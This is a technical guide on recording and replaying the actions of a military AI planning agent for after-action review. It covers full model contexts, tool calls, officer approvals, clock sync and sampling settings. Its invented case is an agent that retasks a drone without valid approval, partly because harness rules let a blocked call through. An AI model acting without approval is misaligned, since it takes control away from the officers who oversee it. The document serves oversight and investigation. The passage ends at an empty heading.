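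Before the first session, the testers should find the terms that set where the model may run, who stores requests and responses and for how long, and how much notice the vendor gives before retiring a version. A vendor's general agreement with a defense department may not settle these points for a particular trial. If the terms don't cover a point, the testers should plan as if they have no rights on it.

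### A sample requirement

A contractor could meet the requirement "The system shall log AI activity to support after-action review" with a list of 40 session start times. The following version, written for the invented trial with invented numbers, is specific enough that a contractor could fail to meet it.

1. For every model call, the contractor records the complete context, the complete output, the sampling settings and the model version. It also records every tool result and every message or approval from an officer, with the time.
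2. By 06:00 each day, the contractor gives the government test team the previous day's record, in a format the team can read without the contractor's software.
3. The day fails if more than 1% of its model calls lack any of these items, or if the contractor doesn't report a gap. It also fails if anything at all is missing from a session in which the agent retasked a drone.
4. The contractor changes the model, harness, system instructions or tool definitions only with the test team's written consent, and keeps the old version.
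5. For 12 months after the trial, the test team and any independent tester it names may make up to 200,000 calls to the same model version, at no further charge and without asking permission.
6. Before the first session, the test team picks one call from a rehearsal and resamples it 20 times using only the record and the recorded model version. If the team needs missing information from the contractor to do so, the trial doesn't start.
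7. After two failed days, the trial stops until the contractor has repaired the recorder and passed the rehearsal check again.

Retasking sessions have a stricter rule because a 1% loss would leave gaps in many incident records. On a day of 2,400 calls, it allows 24 incomplete ones. If the losses are random, the chance that all 38 calls up to the incident are complete is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%, so nearly one such inquiry in three would have a gap in its record. Testers can sometimes rebuild a missing context from the next one, but not if the harness compacted the history in between. The contractor can't know in advance which session will contain the incident, so the only safe way to satisfy the third clause is to record every session completely.

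## Recording what the model was shown

Under the sample requirement, the contractor must record the complete context of every model call. The prompt template, a record of what the officers typed, or a copy of the chat window would not be enough, because none of these is the complete context.

A prompt template is a fixed text with placeholders that the harness fills in when it runs. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to publish their templates with representative filled-in examples. These examples show what kind of input a model received, but an inquiry into one drone needs the actual input to a particular call.

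A record of what the officers typed leaves out everything the harness added. A chat window leaves this out too, and it still shows early messages after the harness has compacted them out of the context. A tester who reads the window may assume that the model still had them.

Testers should record the exact input of each call, in the order and format the model received it. They can store repeated text once if they can still rebuild every context exactly. Models can be sensitive to format. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which prompt formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

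### Interaction logs and runtime traces

The same guidelines, written for software engineering research, define two kinds of session record, and the distinction is also useful in a test plan. An interaction log contains the prompts sent to the model and its responses. For an agent, it also covers exchanges with people, including approvals and rejections. A runtime trace contains each tool call with its arguments, result and place in the sequence, and shows which configured files the agent actually loaded. The guidelines recommend both for agents because "neither tells the full story on its own".

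In the drone incident, the interaction log would contain the officer's "yes, go ahead" and the runtime trace would contain the retasking. A contractor could hand over both and still leave out the context of call 38. If the interaction log covers only conversations with officers, text that the harness wrote for the model may appear in neither record. The runtime trace holds each result as the tool returned it, but the harness may have shortened that result before the model received it. A contract that uses these terms should define the interaction log as the full request and response at every model call.

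### What investigators lose without the inputs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the inputs help in finding the cause of a failure. They ran three agent systems on web research and programming tasks. One system assembles a new team of agents for each task, another directs a fixed team, and the third is a single programming agent. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. A program between each system and its model logged every request and response, along with any tool interactions it could observe.

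Three people with experience in debugging such systems then read the failed runs. For each run, they marked the responsible agent or component and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Their first labels agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement). They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

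The experimenters next tested whether a language model, GPT-4o by default, could find the same component and step. In the main setup, the model worked as an agent that could open individual steps of the trace, and it had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. They then repeated the search with parts of the trace removed. The "metadata" included the task instruction, the agents' configured prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. The "inputs" were the complete contexts that the agents received at each step. Removing both left only the outputs and tool logs.

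| What the trace contained | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figures of 76% for the step and 22% for the agent are relative gains. The full trace raised accuracy on the step from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points, and accuracy on the agent by 12 points. In one place the paper calls these figures drops, but the losses measured from the full trace are about 43% and 18%. The absolute losses are nearly equal, so the step looks much more sensitive to missing information mainly because GPT-4o found it less often to begin with.

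Removing only the inputs eliminated 11 of the 13 points on the step. Chen and colleagues explain that a sequence of outputs shows what happened in what order, but not what information each component had when it acted. With the inputs, an investigator can tell whether a component reasoned badly or received incomplete or altered information, which the drone inquiry also has to determine.

The experiment doesn't show how well people would do without the inputs, since the annotators always had them. In a separate check of 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21%. Even with full traces, GPT-4o missed the decisive step in 70% of runs, and letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the failed system raised its accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A newer model might do better with any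 of these traces.

### The parts of a context

For every call, the record needs to include the filled-in text of the system instructions, including values that the harness inserts, such as the time or the duty officer's name, because the harness may change a value during a session.

**Tool definitions.** Baltes and colleagues note that the selection of tools, the wording of their descriptions and even their order influence which tool a model picks, so testers should keep the exact text. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, recorded agents working on a set of command-line tasks. Every session began with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions (roughly 68,000 characters, at four characters per token), followed by 26,000 to 27,000 characters of system instructions. The instructions differed slightly between sessions,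 so a single stored copy would have been wrong for most of them.

The **message history** includes the officers' messages, the model's earlier outputs and the tool results, all as the harness presented them to the model. Testers also need to record each tool result as a separate event, with its time and source, but this record doesn't replace the copy in the model's context.

**Memory files.** Some agents keep notes between sessions, and the harness loads these into the context. The agent may rewrite a file later the same day, so recording only its name isn't enough to show what the model saw. The fact that a file exists also doesn't show that the harness loaded it, or loaded all of it.

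**Images.** A harness may shrink or convert a map before sending it to the model. The record should contain the image the model received, because a label that is clear on the original may be illegible on the smaller copy.

**Dropped or summarized text.** Even an exact copy of the context may not show that the harness removed text, so testers also need the removed text and the procedure the harness used to shorten the context. Baltes and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers describe how they truncated, summarized or split long inputs. If the harness calls a model to write the summary, the record should include the context for that call too.

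### Retrieved passages

Retrieved text is the part of a context that contractors are most likely to store as a reference, since the documents already exist elsewhere. But if someone changes the documents after the trial, the reference may no longer lead to the text the model was shown. Suppose that at call 31 of the invented session, the harness searched the brigade's orders and inserted a passage that read "Do not delay reconnaissance of the river crossing". A week later, headquarters deletes that sentence from the order.

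If the record contains only the search query, testers can run the search again, but it will return the amended order or some other document, with no warning that the result is different. They might resample call 38 with the amended order, see the agent wait for approval every time, and wrongly conclude that the retasking was a fluke. The same can happen even if nobody edits the order, because a newer document may rank above it.

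A document identifier with a version hash prevents this mistake. When the testers fetch the order, its hash doesn't match the recorded one, so they know they have the wrong text. They can recover the right text only if someone kept the old version. Even then, the record has to state which part of the document the harness inserted, because retrieval software usually splits documents into pieces and a later release may split them differently.

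Storing the passage itself lets the testers resample call 38 even if headquarters later changes the order. They should store the identifier and hash next to it, because they can't tell from the passage alone whether the order was already out of date during the trial. An edited replay may also include a new search, which needs the whole collection as it stood that day. The unit should keep a dated copy of the collection and make a new one whenever the documents change. Baltes and colleagues also recommend sharing a snapshot of such data where confidentiality allows.

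### The context of call 38

The table lists eight items that were in the invented agent's context when it retasked drone 4, each with a shortcut that would lose it.

| Part | What the model received | Shortcut | What testers would have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "Ask the duty officer before retasking. Duty officer: none." | Store the template | A placeholder for the officer's name |
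| Tool definitions | A retasking tool that "checks for approval automatically" | Store the tools' names | The name without the false description |
| Summary of calls 1 to 17 | Drone positions and fuel levels only | Copy the chat window | An officer's message from call 6, "ask me before every move", which the summary left out |
| Memory file | "The major accepts approval after the fact" | Store the file's name | The file as the agent rewrote it that evening |
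| Retrieved passage | "Do not delay reconnaissance of the river crossing" | Store the query | The amended order |
| Map image | A small copy on which the airspace boundary is illegible | Store a link to the original | A sharp map with a clear boundary |
| Drone list | The first 20 lines | Store the tool's own result | The full list, including "drone 4: reserved" on line 23 |
| Officer's message | "Approval received: yes, go ahead" | Store the typed words | "yes, go ahead", which the officer wrote about drone 2 |

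A real context would rarely contain so many problems at once. The chat window, the original map and the full drone list are the most misleading substitutes, because they contain information the model didn't have. A tester who relied on them would think the agent had ignored an order, a boundary and a reservation.

In the last row, the typed words suggest that the agent misapplied an answer about a different drone. The exact context shows that the harness had put the label "Approval received" in front of the answer without naming the drone. The testers could remove that label, resample the call and see whether the agent still retasks drone 4. If they had stored only the typed words, they wouldn't know that the harness had added the label.

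### Where to place the recorder

Testers can capture a context inside the harness, at a proxy between the harness and the model, or in the inference server, which is the software that runs the model.

A recorder inside the harness can note the source of each piece of text, such as the document a passage came from or the messages a summary was based on. It can also keep the text that the harness removed. But it misses any change that other software makes after the harness sends the request. It also depends on the contractor's code, so a bug could make the logged context differ from what the model received.

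A proxy receives each request from the harness, stores it and forwards it to the model. Chen and colleagues used one so they could record three different systems without modifying them. Gretz and colleagues used a similar gateway that records each model call in full as it crosses the network. Testers can run a proxy themselves, which makes the record less dependent on the contractor. However, a proxy receives only the finished request, so it can't record what the harness left out or which document a passage came from. It captures most tool results only when they appear in the next request, so if a session ends right after a tool call, the final result is missing. It also misses calls that take another route, such as summarizing requests the harness sends to a second model at a different address.

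The proxy's position matters if other software also handles the requests. Gretz and colleagues warn that a gateway that converts requests between OpenAI's format and Anthropic's may introduce errors. A proxy in front of such a gateway would record the request before any errors were introduced, so the proxy should sit between the gateway and the server.

The inference server is the only one of the three places where testers can capture the final sequence of tokens. Before the model runs, the server uses a template to merge the instructions, tool definitions and messages into one text, and it may cut input that is too long. A recorder there captures the result of both steps, but it doesn't capture where the text came from and may not show which officer's session a request belonged to.

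The brigade can use all three because the invented agent's model runs on the vehicle's own server, not a vendor's. The proxy's copy should be the main record because it is complete enough to send to the model again and the testers control it. The harness should add a log of document identifiers and removed text. The server should store the token sequence, or at least the number of input tokens, which would reveal whether any input was cut after it left the proxy.

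The recorder should also keep failed requests. Gretz and colleagues omit failed retries from their published sessions, which is reasonable for testing how much load a server can handle. In an incident inquiry, however, investigators could compare a request that the server rejected as too long with the shorter one that followed, and see exactly what the harness removed.

### OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default

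Many contractors will offer a recorder based on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for model calls, retrievals and tool calls. A span is the record of one such operation, with its start and end times. These fields matter most for replay:

| Field | Content | Status |
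|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | System instructions, if the software sends them separately from the messages | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The message history, in the order in which the model received it | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's outputs | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tool definitions | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | The search query | Opt-in |
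| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The retrieved documents, with at least an identifier and a relevance score for each | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What a tool received and returned | Opt-in |

An "opt-in" field stays empty unless someone turns it on. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. With default settings, the brigade would therefore have a record that a model call took place, and probably of how many tokens it used, but not of any text in the invented context.

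This default probably still applied in the second half of 2026, though there is little evidence about the latest version. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* states that the project now maintains these conventions in a separate repository. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, described that repository as still in development, with content capture still opt-in.

Different releases of OpenTelemetry can also produce different records. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with the three fields for instructions, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older recorders to keep their existing format as the default, so a newly installed recorder may still use the old format. The record should include the number of the version that produced it.

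Even with the fields turned on, the conventions let recorders filter or truncate instructions and messages, so testers need to check that filtering and truncation are both off. The retrieval field doesn't require the passage text or a document version, so it is a weaker record than an identifier with a hash. The passage is preserved only if the harness put it in the messages and the recorder captured those in full.

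For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. That could suit a brigade that wants to keep orders in a protected store. But the conventions don't yet define a common format for these references, so the contractor and the testers have to agree on one. Otherwise, the testers may be unable to match the contexts to their spans.

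A complete OpenTelemetry record can support a replay. Gretz and colleagues released 10,056 agent sessions in this format, with full messages, tool definitions and request settings for 241,674 model calls. Their software can resend the requests to a model. They compared their format with five others and found that none keeps the structured content needed to replay requests word for word. One replaces the message text with hashes. The brigade should still keep the proxy's raw copy of each request, because OpenTelemetry rearranges messages into its own structure, and converting them back might not restore the exact text the model received.

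## Recording tool results, surroundings and operator actions

An exact copy of the context at call 38 shows what the model received before it retasked drone 4, but not whether the drone got the order, whether the radio link was working, or how long an officer looked at the draft. To learn those things, testers need records from the tools, the surrounding systems and the staff. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026), which defines terms for research agents in particle physics, counts errors, retries and human interventions as part of a trajectory, partly to help distinguish scientific failures from infrastructure failures. Investigators of the drone's retasking likewise have to distinguish a bad decision from a broken radio link.

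### What to keep for each tool call

| Field | Why testers need it |
|---|---|
| Tool name and version | An update can change what a tool does without changing its name |
| Arguments, as the model wrote them and as the harness sent them | The harness may fill in a missing value, such as "priority: urgent" |
| Full result, including error messages and timeouts | "Approval refused" and "approval service offline" put the agent in different positions |
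| Start and end times | A drone position may be a minute old by the time the model receives it |
| Attempt number | A successful retry can hide the failed attempt before it |
| Permission decision | It shows whether the harness checked the call, and which rule let it through |
| Effect on outside systems | Only the drone's control station can confirm that the drone took the order |

Existing recorders capture much of this. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work. The system writes one record for every model call and every tool call. A tool call's record contains the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value, any error and the call's duration.

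A contractor who follows the OpenTelemetry conventions could still lose the error messages that the model received from failed tool calls. The conventions define the result field only for successful calls. For failed calls they require an error class, such as "timeout" or "500", but not the message itself. They also leave developers to add recording by hand for any tool that automatic recorders don't cover, which probably includes a drone tool written for one trial.

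The recording should also include tool calls that never ran. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in permission rules, requires the trace to include a permission decision for every attempted tool call. A denied or cancelled call gets its own outcome instead of appearing as an ordinary execution. Suppose the harness in the invented trial had blocked 11 unapproved retaskings before a faulty rule let the twelfth through. A log of executed calls would contain only one of the agent's 12 attempts.

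Khatchadourian points out that when a run's log shows no tool calls, the agent may have chosen not to use a tool, or the recorder may have missed the calls. The recorder should therefore write an entry whenever a model output contains no tool call.

### When a call times out

Effects on outside systems are the hardest thing to record. If the harness sends a drone a retasking order and the link drops before the drone confirms it, the harness logs a timeout. The drone may have changed course, or it may still be flying its old route.

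*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent asks a support service to create a ticket, the service creates it, and the agent's software crashes before saving the reply. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may leave out the call or show it without an answer. Jarmak recommends separate entries for sending a request, receiving the reply and saving the result to disk. These entries show investigators which part is uncertain, though they don't settle what happened.

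If the harness then retries the call, it may repeat an action that had already worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared agents that retried after an unclear failure with agents that first checked whether the original call had worked. Checking significantly reduced duplicate effects in every setting tested. In a demonstration by Jarmak, a program crashed after requesting a change to a code repository. The simple version repeated the request after restarting and reported success. A guarded version made the request only once, marked the job as failed and asked a person to check.

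The harness should give each drone order an identifier and reuse it on every retry, and the control station should log the same identifier so that testers can match the two logs. For example, the harness might send order 771, which tells a drone to turn, twice. If the station's log shows that it carried out the order once, the drone turned once. If the log doesn't contain order 771, the drone either didn't turn or turned for some other reason.

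The case for such detailed entries rests mostly on reasoning about design. Jarmak acknowledges that no controlled study compared either of the two systems cited in support with plain transcripts. Still, an investigator can't answer a question about the control station from a transcript that doesn't mention it.

### Why testers can't fetch field results again

Chawla and Koul list changes in outside data as one reason that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a failure. In an office, testers can sometimes recover the old data from a document's version history, but most results in the invented trial have no such history. The drone has since left the road shown in the 10:31 camera frame, and new entries in the position table overwrite the old ones every few seconds. A platoon leader who gets the same question the next day may answer differently because he or she already knows how the day ended.

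Other systems may keep their own logs, but these don't always contain what the tool returned. A drone's onboard log could place it over the river at 10:31, while the tool gave the agent a position from 40 seconds earlier, before the drone reached the water. Testers should use the onboard log to check whether the tool's answer was accurate. If they put the accurate position into a replay, they would be testing a decision the agent never faced.

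A controlled replay can only return tool results that were saved, so the recorder has to save each result when it arrives, before the harness shortens or reformats it. This includes camera frames, even though images and video take up far more space than text.

### Files, permissions, links and other agents

Some conditions affect the agent but don't appear in any tool result. If the link to the duty officer is down, an approval request may wait in a queue for ten minutes. Without a log of the link, it looks as though the officer ignored the agent. An administrator may also give the agent's account permission to retask drones on Tuesday morning, so that a call that would have failed on Monday now succeeds. This change in permissions could look like a change in the agent's behavior.

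Other agents need their own records, with session identifiers that testers can match. If a second agent manages airspace and marks drone 4 as free in a shared database, the first agent's record contains the entry but not the reason for it. To find the reason, testers would have to trace the entry to the second agent's record.

Testers can save files and databases as full snapshots or as a log of changes. Full snapshots are easy to restore, but they take more space and don't record what happened between them. A log takes less space and records the changes in order. To rebuild the state at call 38, however, testers need a starting snapshot and every change from then until that call, and one missing change can make all later states wrong.

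Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how little an agent's surroundings usually change. Their agents repaired software inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. From one step to the next, on average about 0.005% of the file system and 12.2% of the working memory changed. DeltaBox saves only these changes. The table compares it with two sandboxes that run as virtual machines:

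| System | Time to save a state | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

Saving less explains only part of the difference. E2B already used incremental snapshots, and more than half of its restore time was spent waiting for the agent to respond. DeltaBox restores in 2 ms only when a copy of the process is still in memory; otherwise it takes about 9 ms. Dong and colleagues built it for agents that try many solutions and backtrack often, so it discards states the search can no longer use. A brigade that wanted an archive would have to turn off this discarding. The measurements don't show how much disk space a day of field sessions would need.

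Dong and colleagues also warn against combining files and memory from different moments. In the invented trial, combining a 10:30 copy of the drone database with a 10:31 copy of the harness's memory could produce a state that never existed.

AgentRewind saves a version of the agent's working folder after every model or tool call and records which versions came before and after the call, so testers can trace each change to the call that made it. It can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service, and it leaves passwords and some settings files out of its snapshots. If one of those files sets the agent's permissions, testers need to record the permissions separately, without the passwords.

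The brigade could take a full snapshot of its drone database, files and permissions each morning and log every change during the day. In the evening it could apply the log to the morning's snapshot and compare the result with the live database. If drone 4's status differs between them, for example, the log missed a change. The brigade can't take a snapshot of the division's network, so it should log everything that arrives from there.

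### What the officers did

The record should contain these actions by the staff, each with the person's role and the time:

- **Requests**, in the form the officer made them. Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT takes drawings on a shared map, so a log that keeps only text would miss an arrow across a river.
- **Approvals and refusals**, with the exact version of the draft that was on the screen.
- **Edits**, with the text before and after. If an officer rewrites half of an order and then approves it, the approval is poor evidence that the agent's draft was good.
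- **Overrides**, such as stopping the agent or flying a drone by hand. Testers' own interventions count as well. Zhuang and colleagues logged four occasions on which they had to stop a stuck program, and repeated each affected task without interference. A field trial can't repeat the morning, so the log has to be enough.
- **Orders given by voice**, which may be the only trace of an approval or a refusal.

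A single word in a log can hide most of this. Take an earlier moment in the invented trial, when an officer did approve a drone's new task:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:12:00 | Draft 1 appears on the officer's screen. Drone 2 stays north of the river. |
| 09:12:40 | The agent replaces it with draft 2. Drone 2 crosses the river. |
| 09:12:42 | The officer presses "approve". |

The officer probably meant to approve draft 1, because draft 2 had been on the screen for only two seconds. If the log contains only "draft 2 approved", investigators will assume that the officer agreed to the crossing. Measuring the approval time from the first request would mislead them further, because the officer would appear to have thought for 42 seconds. The interface should therefore log when each version appears and send an identifier of the displayed version with the approval.

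The officer may have discussed the crossing by radio beforehand, so two seconds doesn't prove carelessness. Investigators can use the timing only to decide where to look. Timing matters more as AI shortens decisions. CBS News reported a targeting decision in Morocco that took three minutes, but not how much of that time the human who approved the target had.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) explains that a digital signature can prove who held the key, but not that the person understood and intended the specific effect. If several officers share one login on a tablet, the signature doesn't prove which of them pressed the button either.

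The log also needs to show whether the decision had any effect. Jarmak describes reviews that record a person's rejection but still allow the software to continue. The harness should record that it held the call until the answer came, and what it did next.

Voice is the easiest channel to miss, because no software would log an officer calling "hold drone 4" across the tent. Microphones or headsets can capture such orders, and testers should keep the audio because a transcription tool may turn "drone 4" into "drone for". Human observers can add what microphones miss. In the invented trial, an observer could note that the duty officer was on the radio when the approval request appeared. *Joint Measurement Operations Controller (JMOC)*, a report on a project for the US Army Research Institute, argues that combining observers' measures with system data gives a more complete picture of how trainees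 perform.

### A three-second clock error

An inquiry can depend on which of two events came first, and their timestamps often come from different clocks. Suppose the agent retasks drone 4 at 10:31:02 and the officer approves the move at 10:31:04. The agent has acted without approval. But the officer's tablet runs three seconds slow, so it logs the approval at 10:31:01. The merged log then shows the approval first, and the agent appears to have waited for it.

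Let $g$ be the time of the action minus the time of the approval, and let $\delta$ be how far a clock runs ahead of the true time. Then

$$g_{\text{logged}} = g_{\text{true}} + \delta_{\text{server}} - \delta_{\text{tablet}}$$

Here the true gap is −2 seconds, the server's clock is correct and the tablet's $\delta$ is −3, so the logged gap is −2 + 0 + 3 = +1 second. A tablet that ran three seconds fast could make an agent that waited look as though it hadn't.

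Clocks drift, so testers should set every device from one time source and log each device's offset from it at least at the start and end of the day. If every clock is within half a second of the true time, the logged order of two events is reliable when they are more than a second apart. A unit that trains under GPS jamming will need a time source that doesn't depend on GPS.

Jarmak warns that unsynchronized clocks can make events appear in the wrong sequence, and recommends identifiers that link each event to the one that caused it. If the retasking order carries the approval's identifier, the approval must have come first, whatever the clocks show. Without such a link, the harness's own sequence of events is the best evidence, because it uses a single clock.

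Even with perfect clocks, the time at which the officer pressed "approve" doesn't show whether the agent waited for the approval. If the officer presses the button at 10:31:01 and a weak link delivers the approval at 10:31:09, an agent that acts at 10:31:03 has acted without it. The record should contain the time the officer pressed the button, the time the approval reached the harness and the first model call whose context included it.

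### What after-action reviews already use

Armies have reconstructed training battles from recorded data for decades. The U.S. Army Research Institute describes the after-action review as the Army's method for giving a unit feedback on its performance in a collective exercise. Units need the review because confusion and stress obscure how individual actions led to the outcome, and even the people running the exercise may not see the connection.

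Much of the data comes from instruments that soldiers and vehicles carry. The U.S. Army describes a home-station training system in which a small radio and GPS unit sends movement and weapon events to exercise control, where analysts watch them on workstations and prepare the review. FAAC's *SMOTAR Software*, a manufacturer's description of a similar product, lists position, heading, speed, weapon events and whether each player is "alive" or "dead". Soldiers can then watch a replay of the fight. Defense One's *High-tech soldier tracking system not quite on track* (2009) describes a replay of an ambush at Gowen Field, Idaho, with red lines for enemy fire and blue lines for fire from friendly forces. The system's makers acknowledged some trouble with radio communications, so gaps in field records are an old problem.

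The National Training Center at Fort Irwin has also archived communications tapes, operations plans and videotaped reviews. Together, such sources could show when drone 4 turned and what an officer said on the radio. They would not contain the agent's context, the drone list it received or the draft on the officer's screen. A soldier can explain a decision at the review, but these instruments show no sign of a planning agent's decision until something moves. The brigade can still use exercise control's data to check the agent's tool results, because that data comes from a separate system.

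Developers are now adding AI to after-action reviews. Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* reports that the defense company Saab has a tool that automates these reviews. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a more ambitious tool, ARCADE, with a US Air Force unit that experiments with uncrewed jets flying alongside crewed aircraft. ARCADE takes in pre-mission information and flight data, and pilots can then question it in the debrief as if it were the uncrewed jet's pilot. The laboratory has delivered a prototype for user testing.

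Jeff Groll, a team member and former fighter pilot, says that pilots could find the same information in the raw data, but that ARCADE saves time when a debrief involves dozens of questions. So ARCADE makes a record easier to search but doesn't fill gaps in it. In its account, the laboratory doesn't mention storing model contexts or outputs, or say that a language model flies the aircraft. Andrew Heier, who leads the program, acknowledges that hallucinations and bias are a problem for ARCADE too.

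A similar assistant could help the brigade find call 38 among a day's 2,400 calls. But if an officer asked it why the agent moved drone 4, the assistant would generate a new explanation from the record, and that explanation could sound convincing even if the record lacked the approval label or the failed tool call. The same applies if the officer asks the planning agent itself. Testers should require such an assistant to cite the entries behind each answer, and should read those entries.

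### Consent and the effect of being recorded

A record that times approvals to the second and captures screens and voices also shows how well each officer works. Jarmak warns that stable identifiers can reveal sensitive relationships between people and actions, and that a central store of traces gives its holder a great deal of power to observe. Surapani and colleagues add that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. Both recommend limits on access and retention.

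Jarmak also recommends redaction, which conflicts with replay. If testers remove an officer's name from a recorded context, they no longer have the text the model received. They should keep the original under restricted access and make a redacted copy for everyone else.

Consent is difficult in a military unit because an officer can't easily refuse to take part in a trial that a commander has ordered. Before the first session, the testers should tell the whole staff what the recorder captures, who can see it and when they will delete it. They should also ask a legal adviser whether the trial counts as research on human subjects, which may require formal consent, and whether separate rules apply to voice recording. The commander could promise in writing not to use approval times in anyone's performance evaluation. Officers should be able to mute a microphone for a private conversation, as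 long as the recorder logs the gap.

There seems to be little published evidence on how military staff behave when testers record them working with an AI agent. They might read drafts more carefully than usual, or delay approving them so that the log looks better. They might also discuss doubtful plans outside the tent, which would keep the orders the testers most need out of the record. If the median approval time in the invented trial fell from 25 seconds on the first day to six on the last, being recorded might have slowed the early approvals, though practice and fatigue could also explain the fall. The testers could ask the observers which explanation fits, and should report approval times by day instead of as one average.

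## Recording which model ran and how its output was sampled

To resample call 38, testers need the model that ran in the vehicle and its settings. The invented contractor's name for the model, say "Planner 3", could cover several sets of files, and the same files can behave differently under different software or settings. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, US Space Force officer Levinson (2025) raises the related problem of how an operator could know whether an updated model is still as accurate as the old one.

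### What identifies a model

| Item | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the billions of numbers the model learned in training | A hash of each file, computed on the vehicle's server |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory | The method and number of bits, and whether the server also compresses its cache |
| Added fine-tuning layers (adapters) | Change a model's behavior with a small extra set of weights | A hash of each adapter, and which one was active at each call |
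| Tokenizer | Converts text to tokens and back | A hash of its files |
| Chat template | Merges instructions, tool definitions and messages into one text | The template and the text it produced |
| Inference software | Runs the model | Name, version and all launch settings |
| Processors | Do the arithmetic | Type, number and driver version |

A hash of the weight files reveals any change to them, but it stays the same if someone switches an adapter or edits the chat template. The server should log the hash, the adapter and the chat template whenever it loads a model, because a correct file on the disk doesn't prove that the server loaded it.

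The chat template, which formats messages before the model processes them, is easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the output of the same models on different GPUs, the processors that run most large models. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system instructions. When a test ran past midnight, the date changed, which created apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems. A brigade that resends Tuesday's messages on Friday could get different output for the same reason, so it should resend the recorded tokens or set the template's date to Tuesday's.

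### Hosted models

Vendors often offer a hosted model under both a general name and a dated one. The general name points to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. The dated name should always point to the same weights, but the vendor may still change the surrounding software, the template or a safety filter without telling customers. Testers should request the dated version and record the model name returned in each response, along with any identifier of the server's configuration.

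To notice changes in a model's answers, Levinson recommends a fixed set of about 20 to 50 test cases for each use, which a unit reruns whenever the model or prompts change. A unit with a hosted model could run the set every day, since it may not hear about an update. The set would still miss some changes. If an update altered 2% of answers, 50 cases would have only a 64% chance of including an altered one. A single changed answer could also be ordinary variation.

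Once the vendor retires a model version and no one else holds its weights, testers can no longer resample it, though playback and re-execution still work. Sampling a successor in the same context would measure the successor's behavior, not how likely the old model was to retask the drone. Unless the contract secures a frozen copy, testers should note the retirement date and resample the calls they care about before then.

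### From scores to a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software divides the scores $z_i$ by a number called the temperature, $T$, and converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible at one point in call 38. One leads the agent to ask for approval, one to retask the drone, and one to wait.

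| Token | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| retask | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| wait | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The lower temperature makes the leading token more likely and more than halves the chance of retasking. At temperature zero the formula doesn't work, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

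The software may then remove unlikely tokens. A top-k cut-off keeps the k most probable tokens. A top-p cut-off keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p cut-off of 0.9 removes "wait" at both temperatures. The software then rescales the probabilities of the other two tokens to 73.1% and 26.9% at temperature 1, and to 88.1% and 11.9% at temperature 0.5.

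Finally, the software draws a token with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Suppose the generator produces 0.80, and the software chooses "ask" if that number is below the probability of "ask" and "retask" otherwise. At temperature 1, the probability of "ask" is 0.731, so the agent retasks the drone. At temperature 0.5, it is 0.881, so the agent asks for approval. A tester with the right seed but the wrong temperature would therefore fail to reproduce the incident.

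### Settings requested and settings applied

The harness's request isn't reliable evidence of the settings the server used. Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature. A gateway might drop the setting without returning an error, and the log would then show temperature zero for an output the server sampled at random. If the harness leaves out top-p, a local server may take the value from a file that came with the model, while a server in the rear may use a different default.

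The record should contain both the request and the sampling settings the server applied, including the seed it used if the harness didn't supply one. It should also contain any rule that forced the output into a tool-call format, since such a rule excludes tokens before sampling. If the vendor hosting the model doesn't report the applied settings, the testers should mark them as unknown instead of copying the requested ones.

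### Why the same input and seed can give different output

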